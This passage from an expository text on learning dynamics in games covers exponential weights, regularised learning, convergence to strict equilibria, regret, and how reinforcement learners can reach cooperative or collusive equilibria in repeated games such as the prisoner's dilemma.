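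In the matching game with payoffs of 1 and 0, if the initial weights are equal, a player's odds of choosing A are e^(ηk), where k is how many more times the opponent has chosen A than B. With η = 1, the chance that both players choose A in every round is about 9 per cent. Once each player has chosen A five more times than B, the chance that both choose A in every later round is about 98 per cent. The chance of choosing B falls by a factor of nearly e with each further match on A, so the chances over all future rounds add up to a finite total. Players can therefore stop choosing B altogether, which never happens under reinforcement without rescaling.

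D'Andrea and colleagues prove that, for any strict equilibrium of a finite game, with probability one either the players choose it in every round from some point on or their probability of choosing it tends to zero. They also prove that the actions settle on a strict equilibrium with probability one in coordination games where players earn something only if they all choose the same action.

Where the players start influences which equilibrium they reach. In simulations of the two-action matching game with η = 0.1, players who initially chose A with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 settled on A in 51 per cent of 500 runs. The share was 84 per cent when the second probability was 0.9, and 10 per cent when it was 0.6. As under fictitious play, the players tend to settle on A if the two probabilities sum to more than 1 and on the other action if they sum to less, but here chance can reverse the outcome.

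With a constant learning rate, play rarely converges to a mixed equilibrium. A player's probabilities can converge only if new observations eventually stop changing them. But each observation changes the odds between two actions by a fixed factor unless both would have earned the same in that round. D'Andrea and colleagues prove that play can therefore converge only to equilibria where all the actions a player uses give the same payoff against every combination of actions the others use, not just on average. In matching pennies, one action always wins when the other loses, so the choice probabilities never converge.

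Players may fail to reach even a pure equilibrium if it is not strict. In another of their examples, both players lose 1 if both take a risky action, and otherwise neither gains or loses anything. Both playing safe is an equilibrium, but the players reach it with probability zero. Instead, one player eventually plays safe forever. Both of the other player's actions then give the same payoff, so that player stops learning and keeps choosing the risky action with some fixed probability.

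### Regularised learning

Boone and Mertikopoulos, in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, treat a large family of rules that includes exponential weights. A player keeps a running score for each action, based on observed or estimated payoffs. The player then chooses the mixed strategy that maximises the average score minus a penalty for concentrating on too few actions. The form of the penalty determines the rule. One based on entropy gives exponential weights. A quadratic penalty, with two actions, gives A a probability of

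1/2 + (score of A − score of B)/2,

cut off at 0 and 1, so the player stops using an action completely once its score is one point behind.

Computer scientists often judge such rules by regret, which is how much more a player would have scored by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Boone and Mertikopoulos use a known example to show that low regret does not guarantee sensible play. Each player has four actions, A, B, C and D. A always scores 1/3 more than B, and C always scores 1/3 more than D. If both players alternate between B and D in step, each averages 2/3. Always playing A would have scored 1 against B and 0 against D, an average of 1/2, and no other single action would have done better. The players thus have no regret, although they always choose actions that are worse than an available alternative. As in endless miscoordination, the players' choices are correlated,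 which the averages don't show.

Boone and Mertikopoulos therefore ask which mixed strategies attract the players' actual behaviour. They consider sets in which each player may use certain actions and any mixture of them. Such a set is closed under better replies if a player who alone switches from any point in the set to a strategy outside it always earns less. For penalties that keep every action in use, they prove that a set is stable and attracting exactly when it is closed under better replies. Attracting means that, for any probability below 1, the players' mixed strategies converge to the set with at least that probability if play starts close enough to it.

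A single pure profile is closed under better replies exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the only closed set is the whole game. If each player also had a third action that always lost 3, the set of the original two actions would be closed. The theorem would then show that this set attracts play, but not what the players do inside it.

The result holds for both constant and shrinking steps. It also holds for players who see only their own payoffs, as long as they try every action often enough to estimate the payoffs they don't see. With a constant step, entropy-based rules approach a closed set exponentially fast, and quadratic rules reach it in finitely many rounds.

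### Why strict equilibria are favoured

The rules agree about the matching game much more than about matching pennies:

| Rule | Matching game | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Actions usually settle on a match, but players may miscoordinate for ever while frequencies tend to 1/2 | Frequencies tend to 1/2, actions keep changing |
| Fictitious play with small payoff shocks | Actions settle on a match | Choice probabilities and frequencies tend to 1/2 |
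| Reinforcement without rescaling | Choice probabilities tend to a match, but each player keeps trying the other action | Choice probabilities tend to 1/2 |
| Exponential weights, constant rate | Actions settle on a match | Choice probabilities never converge |

Near a strict equilibrium, every alternative earns the player less per round than the equilibrium action, by at least a fixed margin. After t rounds, the alternatives' total scores are behind by an amount proportional to t, while random errors in the scores typically add up to an amount proportional to √t. The player therefore uses the alternatives less and less, which also makes the player more predictable to the others. Details such as the step size or the form of the penalty affect how fast this happens, but not its direction. The earlier results on misspecified learners rely on a similar margin, calculated under the learner's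 closest models instead of the truth.

At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same average payoff, so none has a margin over the others. Whether play returns to the equilibrium after a disturbance depends on how the other players react and how strongly each player responds to recent events. The same equilibrium can therefore be stable under one learning rule and unstable under another.

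A strict equilibrium can be bad for the players. D'Andrea and colleagues describe a game whose only strict equilibrium pays both players nothing, although they could earn 1 each by playing differently. With exponential weights, play may settle on the strict equilibrium or move away from it forever, each with positive probability.

### Learning to cooperate

So far each player has chosen among the actions of a single round. Players can also learn plans that cover many rounds and may include rewards and punishments. In a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and co-authors, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then returned to high prices. *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024) shows that many such arrangements can be attracting.

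In this model, players repeat a game until it ends at random. Each player has a plan that specifies an action for every possible history of play over a fixed number of recent rounds. After each series of rounds, players shift probability towards plans that would have earned more against the others' current plans. They can also do this using estimates based on their own actions and rewards.

Suppose, for example, that two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is strict. Now suppose that after each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, and that players remember only the last round. A pure plan specifies an opening move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, so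 each player has 2^5 = 32 pure plans.

One of these plans is to cooperate in the first round and after any round in which both cooperated, and otherwise to defect. If both players follow it, each expects to earn 30 points over the series. A player who defects at once earns 5 in the first round and then expects 9 more from mutual defection, for a total of 14. Defecting later reduces the player's total by less on average but still reduces it, so this is a strict equilibrium of the repeated game. Always defecting is also a strict equilibrium. Each player expects 10 points, and a player who cooperates in any round loses a point.

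Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if players start close enough to any strict equilibrium with finite memory, their mixed strategies converge to it with high probability. Small enough steps make that probability as close to 1 as one likes. Cooperation and defection in the example are therefore both attracting.

More precisely, the strategies converge to a set of plans that all lead to the same observed play but may differ in how players would react to events that never happen. For example, a player facing someone who always defects could switch from always defecting to defecting first and then copying the opponent's last move. The observed actions would not change, but the opponent could now earn 27 by always cooperating instead of 10 by always defecting. Learning can therefore converge to strategies that are not an equilibrium, even though the observed play matches one.

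The folk theorem, a classic result of game theory, describes which payoffs are possible in equilibrium when players care enough about the future. Each player has a minimum payoff, the lowest that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Roughly, an equilibrium can give the players any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than their minimum. For games with at least three players who see one another's actions, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that strict equilibria with finite memory can approximate all these payoffs. They start from equilibria by Mehmet Barlo and co-authors, in which players punish any deviation for a while and then return to their original path, and make them strict by extending the punishment by one round.

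Strictness therefore narrows down the outcome much less when players learn plans for a repeated game than when they learn single actions. Both prices close to the competitive level and much higher prices can be attracting. The theorem also requires players to start near the equilibrium, but it doesn't estimate how near. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues cite an example by Yannick Viossat in which a game's only equilibrium is strict, but the replicator dynamics reach it only if they start in a small neighbourhood around it.
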